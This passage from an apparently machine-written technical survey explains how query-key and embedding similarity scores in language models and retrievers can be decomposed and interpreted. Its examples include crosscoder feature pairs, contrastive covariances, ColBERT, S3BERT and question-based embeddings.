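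The terms with a fixed vector also matter. In a multiple-choice question, features for "correct answer" attracted attention partly through the query's fixed vector, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers whatever the query is. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) separates such effects by splitting each vector into its average and the rest, which gives a constant, a main effect for each of the two positions and an interaction. In the head it examines, only a few feature pairs have large interactions.

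A high score does not guarantee attention, because the softmax makes positions compete. A term that adds the same amount to every position's score changes nothing, so the constant and the query's main effect do not affect where a head attends. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that kept attention away from a competing position. The other limitations they list are autoencoder errors, which hid part of the multiple-choice mechanism, and information about word position, which some models add after the vectors r and s.

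Attributions for single examples may not reveal a general rule either. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, examined a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions suggested that it worked for all years from 1000 to 1999, but testing each year showed that it attended strongly only up to 1986.

Two alternatives do not use autoencoders. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, choose a feature in advance and collect query–key pairs that agree on it and pairs that differ. They average the products of query and key components in each group, then subtract one average from the other to isolate the directions for that feature. In Llama 3.1-8B, they use this method to study how heads find which box holds a named object. They split each attention score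 into a part for the object's place in the list, a part for its identity and an unexplained remainder. The method needs no training, but it can find only features that researchers think to look for. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) decomposes the weights W_Q and W_K instead of the vectors, which also turns W_QK into a sum over pairs of parts.

### Models that make the matching visible

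Some models need no separate explanation of how their parts combine. ColBERT, a late-interaction retriever from 2020, keeps one embedding for each token. Using qₜ for the query's token embeddings and cₛ for the passage's, Opitz and colleagues give its score as

score = Σₜ maxₛ qₜᵀcₛ

Each query token contributes the score of its best match, and these contributions add up exactly to the total score. But they don't equal the effect of deleting a word. If "guy" scores 0.9 with "villain" and 0.7 with "Sauron", the explanation assigns 0.9 to "villain". If "villain" were deleted and the other vectors stayed the same, "guy" would match "Sauron" instead, and the total score would fall by only 0.2.

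ColBERT can't be used to explain an existing single-vector retriever, because its encoders have to be trained for token-by-token matching. It also stores a vector for each token instead of one per passage, so the 21 million 100-word Wikipedia passages that Karpukhin and colleagues searched would need over two billion vectors.

Other designs divide the embedding into named parts. S3BERT, which Opitz and Frank introduced in 2022, has separate segments for aspects of meaning such as number, negation and who did what to whom. The dot product of two embeddings is the sum of the dot products of their segments, so no term multiplies one aspect by another. For "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing", the shared concepts raise the similarity and the different numbers lower it.

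Training S3BERT requires an existing sentence encoder, a list of aspects and a meaning graph for each training sentence. Fine-tuning makes the similarity of each segment match a score computed from the graphs, while a penalty keeps the overall similarity close to the original model's. A leftover segment holds what the listed aspects don't cover, much like the error term in the feature expansion. The numbers within a segment still have no individual meaning.

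In a third design, each component of the embedding records the answer to a yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether it is about sports. With answers coded as 1 and 0, the dot product is the number of questions answered yes for both texts. A language model has to answer the questions for the training texts. According to Opitz and colleagues, these models do not yet seem to be as accurate as ordinary embeddings, probably because it is hard to find questions that suit all kinds of text.

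ColBERT's table seems to show most directly which words matched, but Opitz and colleagues warn that matching token embeddings is not the same as matching input words, because each embedding also carries information from its context. Luger and colleagues found an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where an attention head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an apparently irrelevant "a". A table of tokens would show only the match with "a", but the strongest feature pair joined Ivory Coast with Zambia, because an earlier head had copied information to the "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to the "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

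Feature pairs have the opposite limitation, since they show the concept but not the words it came from. A first-order method can trace each activation back to words without losing any matches, because it depends on only one input. Multiplying the share of word s in xᵢ by the share of word t in yⱼ and by dᵢᵀd′ⱼ gives a score for two words and the two features that connect them. If the shares come from integrated gradients, summing these scores over all feature pairs gives the integrated-Jacobians matrix, apart from the autoencoder's errors. However, keeping only the largest activations makes a feature jump from zero to a positive value at some point on the path, and integrated gradients miss the jump because they average slopes. Measuring the shares by masking words would avoid this problem.
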